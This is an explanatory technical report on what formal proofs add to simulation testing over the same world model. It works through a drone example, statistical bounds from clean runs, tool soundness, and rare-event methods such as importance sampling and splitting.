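# What a formal proof adds to simulation testing when both use the same world model

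## The question, its terms and a small example

Engineers use simulation testing and formal verification to check that systems such as microchips, embedded software, cars and robots are safe before people depend on them. Both methods can work from a world model, a mathematical description of how a system and its surroundings change from step to step. To test by simulation, an engineer draws many sample histories from the model and looks for any that end in an accident. To verify formally, the engineer looks for a proof, a checkable argument that some statement holds for every behaviour the model allows. *Algorithms for Validation*, a textbook on autonomous systems by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, covers both as parts of one subject, from sampling-based failure search to formal analysis of the states a system can reach.

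Simulation usually takes much less computation than formal proof. According to *UPPAAL-SMC* (2012), which describes a tool for simulation-based checking of timed systems, it needs far less memory and time than exhaustive methods and is sometimes the only option. A developer who already has a model and a long record of simulated missions without an accident may fairly ask what a proof over the same model would add. A regulator who receives a finished proof has much the same question.

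### The model, the specification and the run

In this report, a world model is a set of states, a starting state and a rule for moving from one state to the next. In recent writing on AI, the term often has a narrower meaning. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) describes an internal representation that lets an AI system interpret its surroundings and anticipate how they will change, typically by learning regularities from data. Our definition includes these learned models, as well as a traffic simulator or a set of equations that an engineer wrote by hand.

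Accurate predictions alone do not make a model a basis for a safety claim. Zou observes that learned world models tend to leave out operating assumptions, uncertainty bounds and safety constraints, although the claim depends on them. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of the field, adds that errors in observation, memory, planning or execution can lead to unsafe decisions. Formal verification forces people to write the assumptions down early. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, list three inputs that any verification tool needs: a model of the system, a model of its environment, and the property to check. *Trustworthy AI* (2020) explains that the environment has its own model to make the assumptions about it explicit. A device driver's environment might be the operating system, while a controller's environment is whatever it acts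 on and senses. "World model" here means the system and its environment together.

Some events in a model carry a probability, such as a one-in-a-thousand chance that a sensor fails. For others, such as whether the next driver at a junction will pull out, the modeller may have no defensible number. The modeller can then list the possible moves and leave the choice open, which is called nondeterminism, and a proof has to hold for every choice. Seshia and colleagues describe this as normal practice for device drivers and similar components, often with an over-approximation, a simpler model that allows every behaviour of the original and possibly more. They doubt that the practice would work for rush-hour traffic, where such a loose model would probably produce too many spurious bug reports to be useful.

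A simulator has to do something at every step, so it cannot leave a choice open. *Statistical Model Checking* (2010), an overview of sampling methods, therefore restricts them to models without nondeterminism. Anyone who wants to simulate the junction must make up the missing probabilities, which become part of the sampling distribution from which the simulator draws its runs.

A safety specification states precisely which behaviours in the model count as failures. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in a survey of safety validation, define a failure as any violation of the specification. Some specifications are easy to write, and Seshia and colleagues give the example of a car that must keep a minimum distance from every object while it moves. The part of the car that distinguishes humans from other objects is far harder to specify, and they suggest stating the requirement for the whole vehicle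 instead. Neither simulation nor proof can show that a specification sets the right requirement. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a list of research priorities for AI safety, distinguishes verification ("did I build the system right?") from validation ("did I build the right system?").

A simulation run is one sampled history of the model from start to finish, which the tester checks against the specification. A run with no failure is a clean run. A proof covers all the model's possible histories. When a proof attempt fails, the tool typically returns a counterexample, a specific behaviour in the model that breaks the specification. When the attempt succeeds, some tools return a certificate, a mathematical object that lets others check the proof quickly.

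*Lecture #1 of Model Checking* (Katoen, 2007) gives a small example of why a formal check can be worth the effort. Three processes share a number x. One adds 1 whenever x is below 200, another subtracts 1 whenever x is above 0, and a third resets x to 0 when it equals 200. A model checker, a program that works systematically through the states of a model, found that x can become −1, although the tests appear to keep it between 0 and 200. When x is 200, the subtracting process can test x and find it above 0. Before it subtracts, the resetting process can set x to 0, and the subtraction then makes x −1. The checker had stored 12,609 states when it found the fault. A random simulation would find it only if it happened to interleave the processes in that order. Katoen fixes the fault by making each test and the change that follows it a single indivisible step.

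### What each method claims

The difference between sampling and proof is an old theme in programming. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) considered a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit integers. There are 2⁵⁴ possible pairs, and trying them all at some tens of microseconds each would take more than 10,000 years. Someone who treats the circuit as a black box can therefore test only a sample, which may miss whole classes of critical multiplications. Dijkstra concluded that testing can be used "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show ...".

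Taken literally, the remark understates what random sampling can show. Suppose an engineer draws N runs and none fails. The next run could still fail. But if the engineer drew the runs independently from a known distribution, they can state with 95% confidence that the in-model failure probability (the chance of failure if the world model were exactly right) is below some number. The 95% describes the procedure. Someone who repeated the whole exercise many times would get a false bound in at most about one case in twenty. How low the number can go depends on N, and *Statistical Model Checking* warns that the sample grows very large when the answer has to be highly accurate.

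If the model allows no failures, a proof can show this for every history in the model, including those nobody would think to sample. If failures are possible but improbable, a proof can bound their probability, for example by showing that it is at most one in a million in the model. Unlike a sampled estimate, a proved bound has no confidence level and can't be wrong because of an unlucky sample.

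All this assumes that the calculation behind the bound is sound, meaning that it cannot return a number on the wrong side of the true value. Value iteration, a standard algorithm for computing probabilities in models of this kind, repeats an update until the numbers nearly stop changing. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards (extended version)* (2024) reports that researchers found this common stopping rule can give arbitrarily wrong results, and then corrected the problem in many settings. According to the same paper, soundness has received little attention in statistical model checking, which estimates the answer from sampled runs. It is therefore worth checking how a figure was computed, whether it comes from a proof or a simulation.

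Neither claim covers anything outside the model. The simulator draws its runs from the model and the proof covers the model's behaviours, so if the modeller forgot about ice on the wings, both methods miss it. Katoen writes that any verification of this kind is "only as good as the model of the system". This is a mild restriction for ordinary software. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) contrasts programs, whose correctness is relative to a fixed and known model of the machine, with robots, whose designers know the surroundings only in part. Even exact dynamics would leave room for mistakes. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026), the world models are programs that exactly reproduce dynamics someone has declared symbolically, so any remaining error is in the specification or in perception, the step that turns the real scene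 into the model's symbols.

### Guaranteed safe AI and its scale of verifiers

In 2024 David Dalrymple and others proposed that AI developers should aim for guarantees of this kind, an approach they called guaranteed safe AI. It has three components: a world model that describes how the AI system affects the outside world, a safety specification that describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces an auditable proof certificate. The certificate shows that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, so the guarantee extends no further than the model does.

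Verification in this framework is a matter of degree. Dalrymple and others rank verifiers from level 0 to level 10, largely by how much of the model the verifier covers and how much its user can say about that coverage. The levels that bear on the choice between sampling and proof are these:

| Level | What the verifier offers |
|---|---|
| 3 | Templated random tests: a person writes the outline of a test and a program fills in random values |
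| 4 and 5 | Fuzzing: a program generates large numbers of unusual or altered inputs in the hope that one causes a failure |
| 6 and 7 | Coverage of the model only in the limit of infinite running time |
| 8 | Known coverage after a finite time |
| 9 | A sound bound |

Dalrymple and others ask for level 8 or above. A procedure at level 8 may still work by search or sampling, provided that its user can state, when it stops, how much of the model it has covered. This excludes checks with unknown coverage, such as a million fuzzed inputs without a failure, which may have touched most of the model or a tiny part of it. It also excludes guarantees that hold only for infinite running time, since they are of little help to someone who must stop the computer and decide. It is debatable where an ordinary statistical bound belongs. It holds after a finite number of runs, as level 8 requires, but it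 is not a sound bound because an unlucky sample can make it wrong.

Everyday usage is even looser. Seshia and colleagues count simulation methods as formal verification if they start from a formal specification and search for violations with best-effort heuristics. Other engineers call these methods "semi-formal". Song and colleagues' definition includes qualitative justifications as well as guarantees. A reader who sees the word "verified" in a safety document therefore needs to find out which statement was established, and for which model.

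### A drone with an unreliable sensor

The comparison can be made exact in a small example, where a drone flies missions of 1,000 steps. At each step its sensor drops out with probability 0.001, independently of the other steps. The drone can fly through up to three dropouts in a row but collides if there are four, and nothing else can go wrong.

What may happen next depends only on how many dropouts have just occurred in a row. The model therefore has five states: zero, one, two or three consecutive dropouts, and collision. Every mission starts with zero dropouts, and a collision is permanent.

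| Current state | Next state if the sensor drops out (probability 0.001) | Next state if the sensor works (probability 0.999) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero dropouts | One dropout | Zero dropouts |
| One dropout | Two dropouts | Zero dropouts |
| Two dropouts | Three dropouts | Zero dropouts |
| Three dropouts | Collision | Zero dropouts |
| Collision | Collision | Collision |

The safety specification is that the drone never enters the collision state during the 1,000 steps. To simulate a mission, a computer makes 1,000 random draws, follows the table and records whether the drone collided. The sensor can work or fail at each step, so there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible patterns, a number with 302 digits and far too many to check one at a time. A proof has to use the fact that only five states matter. This is what Dijkstra meant by "taking the structure of the mechanism into account".

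Four dropouts in a row are improbable but possible, so no one can prove that this drone never collides. The question is therefore how large the in-model failure probability of one mission is, which simulation can estimate and a proof can bound. If the modeller distrusted the figure of 0.001 and instead allowed the sensor to drop out at any step, without assigning a probability, the model would be nondeterministic. A mission with four dropouts in a row would then be a counterexample to the claim that the drone never collides.

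The most doubtful assumption is that sensor dropouts are independent. Rain or glare that blinds a sensor at one step will often still be there at the next, so real dropouts may well come in clusters. Both methods rely on the model's assumption of independence, so neither can reveal that it is wrong. The example is also easier to verify by proof than many real systems because it has only five states, although Katoen lists a train model with 10⁴⁷⁶ states among the successes of model checking.

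The drone can collide only after three consecutive dropouts, and a simulated mission seldom gets that far. Many clean runs may therefore contain almost no evidence about the one state from which a collision can follow, whereas a proof has to cover that state like any other.

Selection means that a developer chose or trained the system because it did well on the checks. Suppose the developer builds many versions of the drone's controller, flies each through the same simulated missions and keeps the one with the cleanest record. That record is weaker evidence of safety than the same record would be for a controller picked in advance, because the developer used it to make the choice. It is not obvious whether selection weakens a proof in the same way.

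Both methods are also subject to model error, the difference between what happens in the world model and what happens in the world. If dropouts cluster, the real risk may be far above both the sampled estimate and the proved bound, and a more precise figure for the wrong model may be of little use. Whether model error cancels the gain from proof depends on how large the error is compared with the uncertainty that the proof removes.

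## Working out what clean simulation runs establish

### Turning a clean record into a bound

Suppose an engineer has simulated N missions without a failure and wants to know how large the in-model failure probability, p, could still be. If the runs are independent, each one is clean with probability 1 − p, and all N are clean with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, which falls as p rises. The engineer picks a small error rate δ, such as 0.05 for 95% confidence, and excludes every value of p for which (1 − p)ᴺ is below δ.

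The largest value of p that the clean runs do not rule out is the solution of (1 − p)ᴺ = δ, which is p = 1 − δ^(1/N). *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives this formula for small medical trials and also uses it to decide how many patients a trial needs. In the paper's example, seven patients without hearing loss are enough to conclude with 90% confidence that a treatment causes it in fewer than 31% of patients, because 0.69⁷ is about 0.07. Six patients would not be enough, because 0.69⁶ is above 0.10.

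When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the engineer needs about ln(1/δ)/p clean runs to exclude a failure probability p. At 95% confidence, ln(1/δ) is almost exactly 3, so p is below 3/N after N clean runs. This is called the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications. At 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. Many programs report a two-sided interval, which reserves half of the error rate for a lower limit, so their 95% upper limit is 3.7/N.

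The result is an upper limit and may be far above the true value. Drug regulators use the rule of three to assign frequencies to side effects that never appeared in trials, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that this can make some of them look more common than they are.

If the drone may collide in at most one mission in a billion, the engineer needs about 3 billion clean runs to show that it meets this requirement at 95% confidence. A drone that only just meets the requirement would have three collisions on average in that many runs, and would have none only about one time in twenty. To have a 90% chance of a clean record, the drone has to be about 28 times safer than the requirement.

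A record with a few failures still gives a bound on the failure probability. If the engineer fixed N in advance and one run failed, the 95% bound rises from 3/N to about 4.7/N. With two failures it is about 6.3/N, and with three about 7.8/N.

### Estimating the probability itself

Often the engineer wants an estimate of p with a margin of error. The natural estimate is the fraction of runs that failed. Okamoto proved in 1959 that this fraction exceeds the true probability by ε or more with probability at most e^(−2Nε²), and the same limit holds for falling short by ε. Allowing δ/2 for each side and solving for N gives

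N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

The Okamoto bound, also called the Hoeffding bound after a more general inequality, requires 18,445 runs for an error of 0.01 at 95% confidence, whatever the value of p. In *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) compare it with the Clopper-Pearson interval, which uses the exact probabilities of each possible number of failures and needs at most 9,701 runs for the same precision. They advise against using the Okamoto bound for probabilities.

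A fixed error of 0.01 is too large to be useful when failures are rare. If all 18,445 runs are clean, the Okamoto bound only shows that p is between 0 and 0.01, so the drone could still collide in up to one mission in a hundred. The rule of three gives an upper limit about 60 times lower for the same runs. Okamoto's bound is so loose here because it has to hold for every p, including values near one half, where the outcomes vary most.

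For rare failures, it makes more sense to set the margin of error relative to p, say 10% of its value. The standard deviation of the estimate is about √(p/N), or 1/√(pN) as a fraction of p. A 95% margin is 1.96 standard deviations, so the engineer needs 1.96/√(pN) = 0.1, or pN ≈ 384. This means simulating until about 384 failures occur, which takes about 384/p runs. This is a planning figure based on the normal approximation, and steered sampling can reduce the number of runs needed.

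| What the engineer wants for a drone with p near one in a billion, at 95% confidence | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| An estimate within 0.01 (Okamoto) | 18,445 |
| Exclusion of one in a billion, if every run is clean | 3 billion |
| An estimate within 10% of p | 384 billion |
| An estimate within one in a billion (Okamoto) | 1.8 × 10¹⁸ |

### Whether the tools reach their stated confidence

Most engineers get these bounds from a statistical model checker, a program that simulates the model and reports an interval with a confidence level. A method's coverage is the fraction of its intervals that would contain the true value of p over many repetitions. Budde and colleagues call a method sound if its coverage is at least the stated confidence for every possible value of p.

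Many popular methods reach their stated confidence only on average over all values of p. *What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) includes several textbook intervals among them, such as the Wald interval, which takes the observed failure rate plus or minus a multiple of its estimated standard deviation. The Wald interval is useless for a clean record, because the estimated rate and its estimated standard deviation are both zero and the interval shrinks to the single point zero. If the drone's true failure probability were one in a billion, a million runs would all be clean 99.9% of the time, and the nominal 95% interval would be wrong every time that happened.

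Budde and colleagues surveyed the default methods of the statistical model checkers they knew of. They used the papers that describe the tools, and for some they also tested a current version or read the documentation. When the user fixes the number of runs, five of eight tools used a sound method for probabilities, although three of the five used the wasteful Okamoto bound. When the user fixes the precision and the tool decides how long to run, only two of ten used a sound method.

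They then measured coverage on 44 benchmark problems, repeating each analysis 5,000 times with a target of 95%. These problems ask for the expected value of some quantity, such as a cost, so the results carry over to failure probabilities only indirectly. With 1,000 runs per analysis, the standard interval based on the normal distribution fell significantly short on 10 of the 44 problems, where its lowest coverage was 90.8%. A method that kept sampling until its interval was narrow enough fell short on 16, and its lowest coverage was 72.3%. The methods with a proof of soundness never fell short.

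The normal interval did much worse in a small model where a rare outcome dominates the average. With 500 runs per analysis, its coverage was about 39%, probably because the rare outcome has a probability of about one in a thousand, so 500 runs miss it about 61% of the time. A safety engineer whose simulations have never produced a failure has much the same problem, since the runs may have missed a rare one.

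For failure probabilities, Budde and colleagues recommend the Clopper-Pearson interval, which Meggendorfer and colleagues found to be the narrowest of those they compared when p is close to 0 or 1. When no run fails, it reduces to the zero-failure bound, so any tool is easy to check. After 1,000 clean runs, the tool should report an upper limit of about 0.003 at 95% confidence, or 0.0037 if its interval is two-sided. A much lower figure means the method is unsound for rare failures.

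### What the bound averages over

Even a sound bound on the failure probability limits only an average over all the runs the simulator might draw, with each situation weighted by how often the sampling distribution produces it. If some condition makes up a fraction w of the runs and the overall bound is B, the failure probability under that condition can be as high as B/w. Suppose a more detailed drone model has fog in one mission in 1,000, and the engineer has shown that at most one mission in 10,000 fails. As many as one foggy mission in ten could still end in a collision.

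The same thing happens within a mission. The simulated drone reaches three consecutive dropouts in about one mission in a million, so a million clean missions probably include at most a handful of visits to that state, and quite possibly none. A single clean visit rules out only collision probabilities above 0.95, at 95% confidence. Even if the drone always collided on the step after three dropouts, all of a million missions would be clean about 37% of the time.

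Whether this matters depends on how people will use the drone. If they fly it in the conditions that the simulator samples, the average is what they care about. If an operator flies only in fog, or if an adversary can jam the sensor, a different probability matters, and the engineer has no bound on it. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) give the same warning about software testing in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. Test cases must be statistically representative of real use, and one user may experience very different reliability from another.

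### Why simulation copes with large models

None of the formulas above contains the number of states in the model. A simulator needs to store only the current state of the run and a count of failures, so its memory use stays constant as the model grows. *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues, 2024) describes exhaustive tools as working on a complete representation of the state space in memory. If the modeller gave the drone a position on a grid of a million cells and a battery with 100 charge levels, the five states would become 500 million. A simulated mission would still consist of 1,000 steps, each needing slightly more computation than before.

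Simulation also works on a black box. *Statistical Model Checking* points out that the method requires only that the system can be run, so it applies to systems with infinitely many states and to components whose inner workings are unknown. If a supplier provides a drone controller as a compiled program or a large neural network, the engineer can still run it inside the simulator. Because the runs are independent, they are easy to spread over many computers.

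The computing time depends instead on the length of a run, the time per step and the rarity of the failure. Missions of unlimited length cause a separate difficulty, because the simulator has to stop at some point. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a coin that has come up tails every time so far. The probability that heads eventually appears is 1 if heads is possible and 0 if it is not, and no finite number of tails can settle which is the case. This problem does not arise for the drone, because its missions end after 1,000 steps.

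### The case against testing for one in a billion

Two papers from 1993 argued that no feasible amount of testing can establish the reliability that society expects of its most critical software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a typical aviation requirement, a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets it runs for about 10¹⁰ hours on average before it fails. Waiting for one failure would take 1.1 million years with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running in parallel. Such systems are expensive, so testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

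Butler and Finelli also examined two ways around this. One is to extrapolate from the rate at which debugging makes a program more reliable. They fitted a trend to published data on six programs and found that, for one of them, the last bug that had to be removed to meet the requirement would take about 340,000 years to appear. The other is redundancy. If three separately written versions of a program vote on each output, and each fails independently once in a million executions, two or more fail together about three times in 10¹² executions. But Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more simultaneous failures than independence would predict. Testers would therefore have to measure joint failures directly to show that they are rare enough, which takes as long as testing the whole system.

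Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion using Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it on the evidence. They used this method because a confidence bound does not directly give the probability that the next mission will be safe. For an observer who starts in a particular kind of complete ignorance, a system that has run for t₀ hours without failure has probability t₀/(t₀ + t) of running another t hours without failure. The chance of it running as long again is therefore one half. Anyone who wants even odds of a further billion hours without failure must first observe a billion such hours, or start with a strong belief that the system is reliable and be able to justify it.

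Both arguments concern testing in physical time on real equipment, and they are strong in large part because such testing is slow. Butler and Finelli acknowledged this by writing the expected time to the first failure as RKt/P, where R is the time needed to test one input, K the number of inputs per unit of time in real operation, t the length of the mission and P its failure probability. For a system that receives one input a month and takes a tenth of a second to test on each, the expected time is only 16 days. They set such cases aside because life-critical real-time systems receive inputs many times a second and usually need most of the time between inputs to process them.

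Testing to a collision probability of one in a billion is feasible for a simple model because the simulation can run faster than real time. One mission has 1,000 inputs, so Kt is 1,000. If a computer can simulate 100 million steps a second, R is 10⁻⁸ seconds. With P at one in a billion, the first collision should then appear after about 10,000 seconds, or less than three hours. Three billion missions would take a little over eight hours, and the 384 billion needed for a 10% estimate would take about six weeks.

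Doing 3 billion runs is much less feasible with a detailed simulator. If each run takes a minute of computing, all 3 billion take about 5,700 years on one machine, or nearly seven months on 10,000 machines. However fast each run is, the number needed grows in proportion to 1/p, so a requirement of one in 10¹² would need a thousand times as many clean runs as one in a billion.

Looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini accept that fast computers have made very extensive simulated testing possible. They argue that confidence then depends more on whether the test harness and the oracle, the code that decides whether a run has failed, are completely trustworthy. If a bug made the drone's oracle miss collisions, the record would look clean no matter how many runs were done. Littlewood and Strigini also say they never set a fixed numerical limit on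 what testing can show, although others often attribute one to them. How much testing is feasible depends on the system and the money available.

### How the calculation goes wrong

The formulas assume independent runs, and an engineer can easily break this assumption by accident. Suppose an engineer spreads 3 billion missions over 1,000 computers and starts the random number generator on each with the same seed. All the computers simulate the same 3 million missions, so the correct bound is one in a million, a thousand times weaker than the one reported. A generator that repeats after 2³² numbers, as some older ones do, causes a similar problem. The drone uses 1,000 numbers per mission, so the sequence starts again after about 4.3 million missions. Runs that share a randomly chosen map or weather pattern are also dependent, and in the worst case the engineer can count only the different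 maps or weather patterns as independent runs.

Another mistake is to stop when the result looks good, for example by restarting the count after every failure until a batch is clean. Suppose a system fails once in a thousand runs and the engineer wants 3,000 clean runs in a row. Each batch of 3,000 has about a 5% chance of being clean. An engineer who blames every failure on a glitch and tries 20 batches has a 64% chance of getting at least one clean batch, which would make the system look safer than it is. If the engineer repairs the system after a failure, the count does have to start again, because the earlier runs tested a different system. Reusing the same tests to choose between versions also introduces selection bias.

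Stopping early can mislead even when the engineer discards no runs. Kueffner and colleagues found that most published methods for models that combine chance with choices compute an interval and check whether it is narrow enough. If it isn't, they draw more samples and compute a new interval, using the full error rate each time. Kueffner and colleagues compare this to repeating an experiment until it "looks right". Each interval would be valid if its sample size had been fixed in advance, but the data determine when sampling stops. In the worst case, a stopping rule that depends on the data is certain to produce an interval that excludes the true value.

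An engineer can check the results after every run without making a false report more likely, as long as every run so far has been clean. Suppose the engineer always reports 3/N as the upper bound on the failure probability after N clean runs. If the true probability is p, the report can be false only if the first 3/p runs were all clean, which has a probability of about 5% however often the engineer checks. Repeated checking can raise the chance of a false report above 5% once a run has failed, or when the engineer uses an interval designed for a fixed number of runs.

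The remedy is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that are all correct at once with the stated probability. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) gives a simple construction, which allows the interval after n runs an error rate of 6δ/(π²n²). These rates add up to δ over all n, so the engineer may stop at any time. The intervals are wider, however. After 18,445 runs at 95% confidence, the margin is about 0.025, compared with 0.01 from the ordinary Okamoto bound. More refined sequences widen the interval less, and Kueffner and colleagues report that their implementation needed on average 50 times fewer samples than the previous state of the art.

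Code coverage is the share of a program's lines or branches that the tests have executed, though people sometimes misread it as a probability of correctness. Two hand-written missions could take the drone through every row of its transition table and reach 100% coverage without bounding how often it collides. Tests with high coverage can also miss faults that depend on timing, such as the one in Katoen's three processes. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a standard that omits guidance on predicting reliability from measures such as software structure, because the available methods did not give results that deserved confidence. Coverage helps find parts of a program that the tests never reached, but it cannot replace N in the formulas.

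## Searching the model for rare failures

Simulation can find many rare failures, including the drone's collision, without billions of runs. In rare-event simulation, engineers steer runs towards failure and then correct the estimate for the steering. They can also use an optimiser to search for a single failure. People often argue for formal proof because simulation needs so many runs to find rare failures, but this argument applies to plain simulation, the weakest form of the method, which draws every run from the model's own probabilities.

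### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, the engineer changes the model's probabilities so that failures become common, then weights each failed run to undo the change. If a run ω has probability f(ω) in the original model and g(ω) in the altered one, its weight is f(ω)/g(ω). To estimate p, the probability of failure in the original model, the engineer adds up the weights of the failed runs and divides by the total number of runs. This estimate is correct on average as long as every failing run is still possible in the altered model.

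Suppose the engineer leaves the drone's first dropout at its usual probability of 0.001, but makes another dropout and a recovery equally likely at each step after a dropout. About 12% of simulated missions then end in a collision. Each dropout drawn with probability 0.5 instead of 0.001 multiplies the mission's weight by 0.002, and each recovery drawn with probability 0.5 instead of 0.999 multiplies it by 1.998. A mission that goes straight from its first dropout to a collision has a weight of 0.002³, or 8 × 10⁻⁹. About 500 missions are enough to estimate the collision probability with a relative standard error of 16%, whereas plain simulation would need about 38 billion.

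A cruder change helps much less. If the engineer raises the dropout probability to 0.005 at every step, she needs about 450 million missions for the same precision. Raising it to 0.1 at every step is worse than leaving it unchanged. 100,000 missions would then produce about 8,600 collisions, but most would come after dozens of other dropouts and have negligible weight. The estimate would depend on the roughly one hundred collisions with no earlier dropout, and it would usually be more than ten times too low. *Splitting for Rare Event Simulation* (2007) warns that it is easy to find examples where a standard rule of thumb for choosing the new probabilities does much worse than ordinary sampling.

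*Cross-entropy optimisation of importance sampling parameters for statistical model checking* (Jégourel, Legay and Sedwards, 2012) gives two conditions for a good change to the model's probabilities. Failures must be frequent, and the failing runs must appear in nearly the same proportions to one another as in the original model. An engineer who meets only the first condition can get a grossly wrong result and be too confident in it, as the dropout probability of 0.1 shows.

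In theory there is a perfect choice, which produces only failing runs, in their original proportions. Every run then has weight p, so a single run gives the answer, but the engineer would already have to know p to make that choice. Jégourel and colleagues work towards it in rounds. They simulate, look at which transitions were common in the weighted failing runs, make those transitions more likely and simulate again. The first round has to produce at least a few failures to show which transitions to make more likely.

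### Importance splitting

Importance splitting keeps the original probabilities, and the engineer defines a series of levels that lead towards failure. The simulator stores the state of each run that reaches the first level and starts new runs from those states. It repeats this at each level, then estimates p by multiplying together the fractions of runs that reached the next level at each stage.

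The natural levels for the drone are one, two, three and four consecutive dropouts, the last being the collision. Suppose the engineer simulates 100,000 partial runs at each stage:

| Level | Chance of reaching it from the level before | Expected successes in 100,000 partial runs |
|---|---|---|
| One dropout | 0.632 | 63,200 |
| Two in a row | 0.00158 | 158 |
| Three in a row | 0.00100 | 100 |
| Collision | 0.00100 | 100 |

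The first chance is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰. The second is larger than 0.001 because a drone whose sensor recovers after the first dropout has, on average, about 580 steps left in which two dropouts in a row could occur. At the later levels, recovery adds too little to the chance to matter. The product of the chances at all levels is just under one in a billion.

If the stages are close to independent, the squared relative error of the product is roughly the sum of (1 − pᵢ)/(npᵢ) over the stages. Here pᵢ is the chance at stage i, and n is the number of partial runs per stage. The sum is 0.000006 + 0.0063 + 0.0100 + 0.0100, or about 0.026, and its square root gives a standard error of about 16%, as with the 500 missions above. On a computer that simulates 100 million steps a second, the 400,000 partial runs take about two seconds, while the 38 billion plain missions would take more than four days.

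*Distributed Verification of Rare Properties using Importance Splitting Observers* (2015) reports that splitting works best with many levels that are equally hard to reach. Four such levels would halve the drone's error to about 8%, but the engineer cannot make the levels equally hard to reach because there is no intermediate step between two and three consecutive dropouts.

Analysts often choose the levels using their knowledge of the system. *Verification of Interlocking Systems Using Statistical Model Checking* (Cappart, Limbrée and colleagues, 2016) simulated the system that controls signals and points at a Belgian railway station, with an error deliberately inserted. The first level was two conflicting routes set at the same time, the second was two trains one track segment apart, and the third was a collision. With 1,000 simulations each, splitting took 257 seconds and plain simulation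 took 1,320, and both gave a collision probability of about 94%. The test shows how much time restarting can save, but it is weak evidence about rare failures because the collision was so common.

Some tools derive the levels from the model automatically. *Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2025) found earlier such methods ineffective when a failure is rare because of the timing of events, and proposes a method that accounts for the model's timers. According to *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026), efficiency still depends strongly on where the tool places the levels.

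### Failures that the steering misses

Suppose the drone can also crash because of a battery fault unrelated to the sensor, with a probability of five in a billion per mission. The true failure probability is now six in a billion. An engineer who splits on consecutive dropouts will almost certainly not see the battery fault in 400,000 partial runs. The estimate will still be one in a billion with a standard error of 16%, and the engineer won't be able to tell from the results that it is six times too low.

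*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) proved that importance sampling can fail in the same way. In its example, a system fails when a normally distributed disturbance is too high or too low, and the engineer samples only around the high threshold. If the thresholds are 5 standard deviations above the mean and 4 below it, about half of the steered runs fail and the estimate settles near 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. The true probability is about 110 times higher, because nearly all failures happen when the disturbance is too low.

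They also tested several methods on a two-dimensional problem with two separate ways to fail. An importance sampler that found only one of them gave estimates that were consistently about 50% too low, even though it often reported a relative error below 5%. An adaptive form of splitting gave estimates 30–40% too low. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which estimates the probability of rare outputs from language models, calls this problem under-coverage. If the altered distribution gives too little probability to some of the failures, their weights can become extremely large, and the estimate becomes unstable or collapses.

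One precaution is to draw half of the runs from the original model. No weight can then exceed 2, and failures that the steering misses can still turn up in those runs. But for such failures the engineer must rely on the rule of three. If a million runs in total include half a million from the original model, and none of those fail, a missed route to failure could still have a probability of six in a million.

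Arief and colleagues offer a stronger remedy. They learn a region that encloses every failure and estimate the probability of landing in it, which gives an upper bound on the failure probability p. In a car-following simulation, they calculate that 1,000 runs, taking about 400 seconds in total, could check a crash probability of one in 100 million, while plain simulation would take 3.7 months. Their guarantee requires that any conditions more extreme than a failing case also lead to failure. Sampling can't establish this because it is a claim about every behaviour of the model, so someone has to justify it by argument.

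### The QComp 2023 comparison

Andriushchenko and colleagues compared five rare-event tools in QComp 2023, a friendly competition for verification tools. They tested the tools on two queueing systems, three networks of chemical reactions and two fault trees, which are diagrams of how component faults combine into a system failure. The ten properties had probabilities between about two in 10,000 and eight in 10¹⁵. The simulation tools ran for 1, 5, 10 and 30 minutes.

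The tool DFTRES uses importance sampling, while FIG and modes use splitting. Ragtimer explores part of the state space and returns a sound lower bound. The fifth tool handled only the fault trees. In this selection of results, a dash means that the tool did not support the model:

| Event | Reference value | Simulation time | DFTRES | FIG | modes | Ragtimer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A queue reaches six before it empties | 9.23 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1 minute | 9.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ ± 3 × 10⁻¹³ | 9.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ ± 9 × 10⁻¹¹ | 9.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ ± 6 × 10⁻¹¹ | – |
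| The same queue reaches six within a time limit | 9.00 × 10⁻⁸ | 30 minutes | 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ ± 5 × 10⁻⁹ | 9.1 × 10⁻⁸ ± 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 9.1 × 10⁻⁸ ± 3 × 10⁻⁹ | – |
| Threshold in a two-reaction network | 3.06 × 10⁻⁷ | 30 minutes | – | – | 3.0 × 10⁻⁷ ± 3 × 10⁻⁹ | at least 3.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Threshold in a six-reaction network | 1.70 × 10⁻⁷ | 30 minutes | – | – | 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ ± 8 × 10⁻⁹ | at least 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
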